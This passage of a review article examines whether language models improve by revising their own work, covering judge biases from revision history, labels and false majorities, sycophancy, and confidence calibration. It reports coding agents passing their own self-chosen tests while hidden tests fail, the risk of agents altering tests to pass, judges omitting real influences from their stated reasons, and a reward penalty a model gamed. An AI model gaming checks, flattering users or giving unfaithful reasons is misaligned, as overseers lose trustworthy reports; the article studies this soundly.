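| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third.)

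The logic results fit the real-gains explanation. The models could check their answers, and revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on the multiple-choice questions. In the reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger for the kinds of question whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), though Stav and colleagues used two language models to rate how checkable each kind was.

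In the word game Codenames, by contrast, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out several words, and there is rarely a single right clue. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop seems to be a quirk of one model, but it shows what happens when a model takes a request to review its answer as a request to change it.

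Stav and colleagues compared self-correction with a single answer, so their gains include any benefit from extra computing time. Even with that advantage, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task in Zhang's wider study of 29 open models. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 combinations for the reading questions, 10 of 28 for school maths and 9 of 26 for questions about cause and effect.

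Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, so they may already have made the corrections that a second pass would find. Lee and colleagues saw some signs of this in *RefineBench*, where most models barely improved. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer and mostly confirmed that its existing solution was fine. Models also tended to stop after three or four turns, although most of their answers still failed the checklist. When the researchers showed them half of the missing items, the models fixed those but still struggled to find the rest.

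The olympiad results show that a reasoning model can improve a lot without an outside critic, but the repeated checks in Huang and Yang's system are far more demanding than a request to "review and improve".

Repeating the simple request to improve doesn't seem to be enough. DeVilling's essay *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* describes ten rounds of such requests to three small, older models. The texts changed less and less, and correctness didn't rise. One outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, increased the amount of change by 28%, but the essay doesn't report a matching rise in correctness.

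### Code and the value of running it

Programmers can test code, so coding agents (models that edit and run programs over many steps) often get better feedback than an essay writer. But when an agent revises its code after a test, any improvement could come from the information in the test results, the chance to try again, or both.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared fresh retries with retries that showed the model its failed program, using three small coding models and 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts. In one condition, the prompt contained only the original task. In the other three, the prompt also included the failed program, along with only a notice that it was wrong, the real test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

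The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. It reached 74.9% with fresh attempts and 68.8% when shown its failed program and the test output, so the 12.2-point gain with self-repair was smaller than the gain from starting again. The test output added nothing measurable over a bare notice that the program had failed, and models that saw their failed program often returned a nearly identical one. The largest of the three models did about equally well with fresh attempts (82.0%) and repair (81.0%).

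The tests still mattered in every condition because they determined when the model could stop. They filtered new attempts, and the model gained little from reading about its mistakes. Huang and colleagues found a similar result for GPT-3.5 in maths. With nine answers per question, copies of the model that debated one another got 83.0% right, while a majority vote over independent answers got 88.2%.

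Larger agents work on whole software projects, where they usually write or choose the tests themselves. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 200 real bugs to fix, with and without the ability to run the project's code. For the two commercial agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, success rates with and without running code differed by only 1.25 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. In 81% to 100% of these agents' failures, the fix had passed the agent's own checks.

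Tests can still be useful. Many of the bugs took only one edit to fix, and the official tests caught failures that the agents missed. But a test that an agent chooses is closer to a self-score than to an independent measure of quality, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the test, so the test can pass even when the code is wrong.

Stronger models still have this problem. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built software features in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. The agents could run their own tests, but hidden tests determined whether each stage worked. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, stages succeeded 68.6% of the time when they ended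 with its own tests passing and 68.1% of the time when they ended with those tests failing.

After an agent failed a stage, it didn't notice the error in about 95% of the following stages. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where it did notice. These agents had tools and several chances to return to their work, but they rarely used them to find old mistakes. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to generate the tests independently and freeze them while the agent repairs the code. The agent then can't make a bad program pass by changing the tests, although the tests may still miss a fault.

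### Results by kind of task

The table compares the tasks on which independent measures, or at least blind ones, show whether revision helped.

| Task | Change in quality | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation in essays | keeps improving | human raters in Pan and colleagues |
| Style, depth and details in essays | levels off or falls after an early gain with GPT-3.5 | human raters in Pan and colleagues |
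| Short replies and acronyms | improves | blind human judges in Madaan and colleagues |
| Translation | reads better, but errors can remain | human raters in Chen and colleagues and in Xu and colleagues |
| Logical formulas | improves a lot | exact checks in Stav and colleagues |
| Other questions with an answer key | small gains, large gains or losses, depending on model and prompt | Huang and colleagues, Zhang and Stav and colleagues |
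| Olympiad proofs | improves with a demanding check | outside graders for Huang and Yang's system |
| Research papers | execution improves, ideas rarely do | model judges in Vats and colleagues |
| Short programs | improves with retries and reliable tests | hidden answers in Verma |

The gains are more convincing where the model can check a definite requirement, such as a comma or a logical formula, than where it has to decide for itself what would make the work better. The library essay falls between these cases because a model can probably fix its grammar, but a stronger argument is harder to recognise.

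In most of the studies with answer keys, the models didn't score their own work. These studies show whether Q rose, but not whether a self-score would have risen by the same amount. A model's logic answers could improve by 20 points while its self-score rose by 40.

The evidence on long-form writing that includes both self-scores and blind human ratings comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Stav and colleagues left out long-form writing, and Wu and colleagues used a single Gemini model to judge GPT-5.5's abstracts. No published study seems to have repeated the essay experiment with a 2026 model, using human raters who don't know which draft came first and copies of the model that score the same drafts with and without the history.

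## Does the score move when the text stays the same?

The experiment by Pan and colleagues can't show which part of the history raised the informed judge's ratings. Other researchers have tested such cues more or less one at a time, keeping a text fixed and changing only its description in the prompt to see whether the score moves as the demand account predicts.

### Revision labels

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested model judges for twelve biases, including what they called "refinement-aware" bias. Six models scored refined answers to 500 questions from a common-sense quiz, the website Quora and a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model scored the refined answer both alone and with its history, which included the original answer.

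| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |

In this study, which later work on model judges often cites, the history raised average scores for four models and lowered them for two, and the mean change across the six was almost exactly zero. Even the largest increase, 0.17 points, was much smaller than the library essay's two-point rise. These averages don't support the description, in the study's discussion, of a judge that "consistently scored refined answers higher".

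The pattern is hard to see in the paper's measure of bias, which records the size of each change but not its direction. By that measure ChatGPT is the most biased judge, at 5.8%, although the history made it harsher. The paper also gives no margins of error for its averages, so the smaller changes may be noise.

The history condition also tests more than the effect of a label. A judge that sees the original answer may score the refined one higher because it looks good by comparison, or lower because of faults in the original. These effects could cancel out within a model, so a small average change could hide larger changes on individual answers.

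Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a simpler cue, just a note that the text was a revision. They asked GPT-5.2 to write 20 "competent but not exceptional" texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers. GPT-5.2 wasn't one of the eight judges, so no model rated its own work.

The paper gives exact figures for the note alone in only two cases, both with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For one piece of creative writing, the average rating fell from 5.00 without the note to 4.80 with it. The note couldn't have raised this rating because the scale stops at 5. The researchers picked this text because they expected a strong response, so the drop may not be typical.

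In the other case, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that a smaller model had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 48 of them without a note and 51 with one. A difference of three messages is no evidence that the note mattered.

So a revision label doesn't reliably raise a score, which counts against the simplest form of the demand account. But calling a text a revision doesn't imply that it has improved. Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a workflow in which only failed work is rated again, so the word may have suggested an earlier failure. Their note also had none of the stronger wording that should move scores most if the demand account is right.

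### A failing score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a version that added an attempt number and a random failing score to the revision note. The judge had no way of knowing that the score was random. Each judge rated each text 100 times per version at each of four levels of randomness, which produced 185,271 usable ratings. The table compares the version with the failing score to the prompt that gave no history.

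| Judge | Change in rating (0–5 scale) | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in rating lies below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though barely so for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the change in its ratings varied a lot between texts. Model size doesn't predict the effect. Ratings from the smallest Llama changed far more than those from the two larger ones, and ratings from two of the strongest models in the group changed most.

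The effect varied with the kind of work. Averaged over the judges, ratings fell by 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. There were just five texts of each kind, so the difference could be due to which texts were chosen. It could also mean that a judge relies less on an earlier verdict when it has something definite to check.

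A false label had a similar effect in the compliance task. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 wrong categories without any history, but only 25 when the prompt included the wrong category as an earlier result. Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a wrong category for each of 219 messages that the smaller model had sorted correctly, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Anchoring doesn't seem to explain every drop in the ratings. GPT-4.1's average for the piece of creative writing fell to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the number itself pulled the rating down, 1.0 should have lowered it more. The judge seems to have responded to the presence of a failed attempt rather than to how badly it had failed.

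For a summary about relativity, the earlier score did affect the new rating. GPT-4.1's ratings averaged 4.25 without a history and 3.82 with one. Among the ratings with a history, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new rating by about 0.27 points. A line through these ratings gives a new rating of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a 3.9.

Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The prompt with the earlier score also contained an attempt number and had a different layout from the bare revision note, so some of the drop could come from those changes. A version with an irrelevant number in place of the score would help separate the score's effect from that of the other changes, but the researchers didn't run one.

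A warning didn't reliably help. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that the history "MUST NOT influence your judgment", but its rating of the relativity summary still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. When they asked it to work through the rubric one criterion at a time, the drop grew to 0.63. But in the compliance task, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, and the model averaged 74.4% with and without the false label. The models Szeider tested were similarly inconsistent when he told them to ignore the language of the reset button.

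### What anchoring does to a loop

The library scorer may have its first score of 6 in the prompt when it rates the revision. Suppose that it would give the revision a score of F if it couldn't see the first score, S₁, and that the first score has a weight of w in its final answer. The second score is then:

S₂ = (1 − w) × F + w × S₁

Subtracting S₁ from both sides gives the rise:

ΔS = (1 − w) × (F − S₁)

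The weight w is between 0 and 1, so anchoring makes the rise smaller. For the relativity summary, w was about 0.27, and the formula matches GPT-4.1's ratings to within about 0.05 points. With the same weight, a revised library essay that would otherwise get an 8 gets about 7.5. If it would otherwise get a 6, the same as the first draft, it still gets a 6, so anchoring to the first score can't create a rise by itself.

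A failed first attempt would also lower the revision's score if it took off a fixed number of points, as in the creative-writing case. GPT-4.1's average drop there was 0.41 on a five-point scale. That corresponds to about 0.8 on a ten-point scale, which would remove much of the library essay's gain.

This makes the essay experiment more surprising. The informed copy of GPT-3.5 had its own earlier scores in the prompt, and they were mostly lower than its later ones, yet it rated the revisions much higher than the blind copy did. If low earlier scores pull GPT-3.5's ratings down, as they do GPT-4.1's, something else in the history must have pushed them up by more than the measured gap between the two copies. This is only a possibility, because Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5.

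After several rounds, anchoring could start to keep a high score from falling as much as it should. Suppose the library essay has reached an 8 and the next revision is worse, so that a fresh scorer would give it a 7. With a weight of 0.27 on the earlier score, the anchored scorer gives it about 7.3, which hides part of the decline. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, so they have no evidence on whether an earlier 8 or 9 would raise a later rating.

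It is also reasonable for a judge's score to move somewhat toward an earlier one. Most revisions keep most of the text, so a real score for the first draft is evidence about the second. The random scores in the experiment weren't evidence of quality, but the prompt presented them as genuine. The result shows that a text's recorded history affects how these judges rate it, so a user who wants an independent second opinion has to leave that history out.

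### Dates and authors

A revision is newer than the draft it replaces, and several models prefer text with a newer date. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt dated each text to either 1950 or 2025, and the researchers then swapped the dates and asked again.

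GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 date, and in 42% when it had the 1950 date. The answers hadn't changed, so the 30-point difference measures the influence of the dates. For stories, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points. Gemini's shifted by 16 points for answers and 4 for stories.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels. On stories, the dates shifted choices by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least affected judge, and by 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, the most affected. Labeling the writer as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices of stories by 74 points. Labels for the writer's gender shifted choices by 6 points at most, and in no consistent direction.

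The judges therefore respond to some labels but not others, and most strongly to those that suggest something about quality, as "improved version" does. However, a date 75 years earlier is a much stronger hint than a draft number, and it is a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation. The results for stories are harder to justify that way. All of these tests also forced a choice between two texts, where a slight preference is enough to change the answer, so a 30-point shift in choices doesn't translate into any particular change on a ten-point rubric.

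The judges tended to favour a text when its label named a human author rather than a language model, and GPT-4o most favoured texts labelled as written by an expert. This seems to conflict with self-preference. If models do prefer their own style of writing, openly labelling a text as a model's doesn't strengthen that preference and may weaken it.

Where a text appears in a conversation can affect its score more than a label does. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models can rate the same work higher when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it. Like self-preference, this bias should affect the rise in scores mainly when the user supplied the first draft.

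### What the judges leave out of their reasons

A scorer's comments may not reveal these influences. In the 2025 experiment with dates, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini mentioned a date or an author label in its reasons. Both justified their choices by clarity, fluency or completeness, even though swapping the labels had changed many of those choices.

The six-judge study found two partial exceptions. On factual questions, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma-3-27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's. Both models' choices still shifted by more than 30 points, so mentioning the date didn't mean they had discounted it. On stories, the mention rates fell to 0% and 5%, while the shifts remained about as large.

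Ye and colleagues also give an example of a judge whose justifications were similar with and without the revision history and never mentioned refinement as a factor. People can be just as uninformative, as the participants in Nichols and Maner's study were.

The prompt in the date experiments asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. A date isn't a feature of the writing, so some judges may have left it out simply because they were answering the question. Whether or not that was the reason, a scorer's praise for the library essay's sharper opening doesn't rule out that the word "revised" also contributed to the 8.

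### Labels without information

Extra text in a prompt can change a judgment even if it is irrelevant to quality. Ye and colleagues added statements such as "Assistant A loves eating pasta" before asking a judge to choose between two answers. The judges changed 12% to 29% of their choices, compared with 8% to 14% when the researchers repeated the question without the statement.

These figures are a baseline for cues that do carry a hint. Ye and colleagues also falsely told judges that a large majority of people preferred one of the answers. Claude 3.5 changed 39% of its choices after the false majority claim and 12% after the irrelevant statement, so it responded to the meaning of the claim. GPT-4o changed 21% in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of pairs, but it suggests that a changed verdict isn't always a response to what the cue implies.

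Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested placebo labels more directly. A language model wrote 1,000 pairs of summaries, with the same meaning within each pair, and five small open models judged them. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels naming the kind of system that had supposedly written each one, with those labels swapped, or with credible-looking placebo labels that carried no information.

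The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the first summary when it gave a direct verdict.

| Judge | No labels | Source labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

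Without labels, the judges' choices were split almost evenly. With placebo labels, all five judges showed a large preference, although Qwen's was in the opposite direction. This looks like strong evidence that a meaningless label can make one of two equal texts seem better.

But swapping the source labels didn't reverse the judges' preference, as it should have if they were following the labels. Every judge still favoured the first summary, three of them by exactly the same margin. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have acted on what the labels meant. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and its judges are much smaller than current commercial models.

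Another part of the experiment looks more like a response to an implied request. Tapwal and colleagues first showed a judge the swapped labels, recorded its verdict, and then revealed the correct labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Mistral and Zephyr had chosen the first summary every time with either set of labels, so the correct labels alone would not have produced these reversals. The correction may have implied that the first verdict was wrong. A request to rescore a revised essay could likewise imply that the score should change.

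How a judge reached its verdict made a large difference. When Tapwal and colleagues asked the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the judges called between 710 and 840 of the pairs a tie without labels, but only between 95 and 240 with placebo labels. So a list of criteria didn't protect the judges from the labels, much as it hadn't protected GPT-4.1 from the earlier score.

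A stricter procedure, in which the judges had to quote evidence for each criterion and then score only from those notes, worked better. The number of ties stayed between 816 and 928 with placebo labels, compared with 824 to 937 without labels. For an essay, the judge would quote the vague opening or the new paragraph before giving a score.

### Invented majorities and newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among their five main judges, but asked them to rate edited images instead of text. For each of 1,196 edits, they gave a judge the original picture, the instruction and the result, and asked for three ratings from 1 to 10. They then changed something that shouldn't affect the ratings and asked again.

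A false claim that a majority had judged the edit favourably raised all three ratings for every judge. When judges chose between two edits, the edit that the claim favoured also won more often. When the claim favoured the edit that people had rejected, every judge agreed with people less often. An opinion in the prompt can therefore still sway newer models, at least when they judge images.

The effect is more consistent than it is large. With the false majority, GPT-5.5's ratings differed from its original ones by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 points in either direction. When the researchers repeated the original question, the ratings differed by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the false majority moved ratings by about 0.5 to 0.6 points, roughly twice as much as ordinary noise. So a one-point rise in a single self-score could easily be due to chance, even for a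 recent model.

Naming a particular model as the author changed GPT-5.5's ratings less than repeating the question did. When Qwen3.5 chose between two edits, swapping their order reversed 60.9% of its choices, while repeating the question in the same order reversed 10.5%. If the draft always comes before the revision, a scorer could therefore favour one of them because of its position.

The contrast between a false majority and a revision note suggests a narrower version of the demand account, in which models may respond much more readily to a stated verdict than to one they have to guess. Judges tend to move toward a verdict when told that most people reached it, but a revision note leaves them to infer whether the change was an improvement.

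### Asking for support or for objections

The most direct cue is an instruction to look for one kind of answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and experiments on it often compare the effect of a user's stated opinion with that of an outright request. *Confirming Our Biases?* made this comparison with 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to geometry. Each prompt stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts also asked the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief.

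A model that ignored the instruction would appear to follow it half the time, because each question came with opposite instructions and one of them would match the answer it was going to give anyway. If the instruction determines the answer in a share f of cases, then:

share of answers that follow the instruction = f + (1 − f) / 2

Gemini 3 Pro's answers followed the instruction 84% of the time, which implies that f was about two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so 59% of the time, which implies that f was a little under one-fifth. The other four models fell between them. When the prompt contained only the user's belief, the models' answers agreed with it between 47% and 57% of the time, which is close to chance.

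The instruction affected answers to factual questions too. Models followed it in 75% of answers about whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Some justified a "no" by citing spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles add up to something else. Their justifications could be correct, but the models had selected facts to fit the request. Similarly, a scorer looking for improvements in the library essay could point to a sentence that is better and overlook three that are worse.

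In the three models with adjustable reasoning, answers followed the instruction about as often at the high setting as at the medium one.

These results may overstate the bias, because a user who asks for evidence in favour of a belief may want a one-sided case, and a model that answers "yes" could be cooperating with that purpose. The experiment shows that a request can determine a model's answer to a yes-or-no question of fact. It doesn't measure how many points a request for praise would add to an essay's rubric score, which may be easier or harder to shift.

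As with flattery, whether the request asks for faults or improvements matters in a loop only if this changes between scorings, for instance from "What is wrong with this essay?" to "How has the essay improved?"

### An unchanged essay presented as improved

None of these experiments gives a model its own unchanged work and describes it as an improved version. Kapetanovic and colleagues came closest by calling unchanged texts revisions, but another model had written the texts, and the note didn't claim that they were better. Ye and colleagues used answers that had actually been refined. The placebo labels in the summary experiment had nothing to do with revision.

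Pan and colleagues accidentally ran something like the missing test when GPT-3.5 returned its essay word for word and then lowered its scores. This happened with only one essay, scored once, and the judge had access to the dialogue, which showed that the author had copied the previous version.

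## Can a model tell better from worse in its own work?

If the library essay's scorer saw no labels, history or earlier scores, nothing in its prompt would suggest a higher second score. But the score could reflect a real improvement only if the model noticed it. In most research on this question, models rate how sure they are that an answer is right, because researchers can check the answer against a key.

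### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers it calls 80% certain, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

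ECE = Σ (band's share of answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and three are right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, however high or low the confidence is overall. Researchers often measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model states 90% and 60% confidence for two right answers, and 70% and 50% for two wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence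 in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, however often it is wrong.

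In a recent mathematics experiment, a model overestimated its ability to solve open problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

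| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 is the difference between its average stated chance of success (61.7%) and its actual success rate (10.3%), apart from rounding. Its probabilities were about six times too high on average, but they were still useful for choosing what to work on. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

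Some of the overconfidence may be a selection effect, since a problem was more likely to make the list if the model had overestimated its chances. The AUROC estimate is also not very precise, because there were only nine successes, several of them on linked problems.

The distinction between calibration and discrimination also applies to essay scores, even though an essay has no single right answer. Here, a model is well calibrated if it inflates scores very little, and it discriminates well if it scores better essays higher than worse ones.

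### Early evidence that models know something

In the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, maths and programming. They then showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that judging improved faster than answering.

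Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The models seem to have learned what level of confidence to state more than how to spot a mistake.

Models of every size were better at classifying answers as right or wrong when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because they may lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible. Models judged one of their own answers better when they were first shown five of their attempts at the question, though the improvement was smaller for long answers in maths and code than for short ones. A self-refinement loop that shows the scorer only the latest draft doesn't provide this comparison.

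### Confidence in current models

Some newer models are still badly overconfident, despite being much more capable. In a test of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. It rated its confidence between 90% and 100% on nearly all its answers, so the ratings did little to help a user find the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence ratings and was close to calibrated in the standard condition.

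On rheumatology questions, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning and 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna. A third model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave confidence scores that were far too high (ECE 0.331) but still ranked its answers well (AUROC 0.811).

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a model that guesses among four options and says 25% every time gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with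 internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can improve its score by getting more questions right, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

The evidence closest to a self-score on finished work comes from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed the finished code change, without running it, and estimated the chance that it worked. In another condition, the copy made its estimate from the task alone, before any solution existed.

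| Model | Actual success | Estimate after seeing the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the work didn't help any of the models separate successes from failures and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before any work was done because the right technical names would be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing code with plausible names, but the code failed. A self-refinement loop scores finished text, which may reassure the model in the same way.

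### What reasoning and training change

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with ordinary versions built on the same base models. The reasoning versions were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, GLM-Z1 was right 82.4% of the time and the ordinary GLM-4 81.4%, but reasoning reduced the ECE from 0.084 to 0.029 and raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.777. Accuracy barely changed, so better answers can't explain much of the gain. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning went on, and got worse when the researchers removed the parts where the model explored alternatives and went back over its steps.

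Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found the opposite when models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a system that could search for evidence. More reasoning probably helps a model weigh what it knows, but it can't provide missing information about what the experts concluded.

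ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results for GPT-5 fall in between, with a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. A library scorer that thinks for longer may therefore notice a gap in the argument, but it still can't discover that a survey of local parents never took place.

Developers can also train models to state accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method called RLCR, which adds a penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. Let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is:

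R = C − (q − C)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% scores 0.36 on average, and one that states 100% scores 0.20, so stating the true probability gives the higher score. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty is a squared difference instead of a logarithm because a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can do best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model with the logarithmic penalty did this, and its ECE and accuracy were both zero. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the ECE was 0.02.

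Studies disagree on how much calibration training helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after such training, a model gave low confidence to most of its errors. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR and similar methods still used only a few confidence values, and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. A scorer that gives only 7, 8 or 9 has a similar problem, because it must either ignore a small improvement or raise the score by a whole point.

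### Picking the best of several attempts

A model can do well on many of these tests just by knowing which questions are hard. Self-refinement requires the narrower ability to tell which of two attempts at the same task is better.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this by having a model answer the same question several times, then showing it the answers and asking it to pick the best. They compared the quality of its choice with that of an answer picked at random from the same set. The tests covered school maths, trivia, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and open-ended instructions, with models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo.

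By the paper's count, a model's choice among its own answers was significantly better than a random pick in only 2 of 56 tests. Both were trivia tests, where choosing raised Llama-2-70B's score from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5's from 67.1% to 69.2%. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored 20.2% when it chose and 37.1% when the answer was picked at random.

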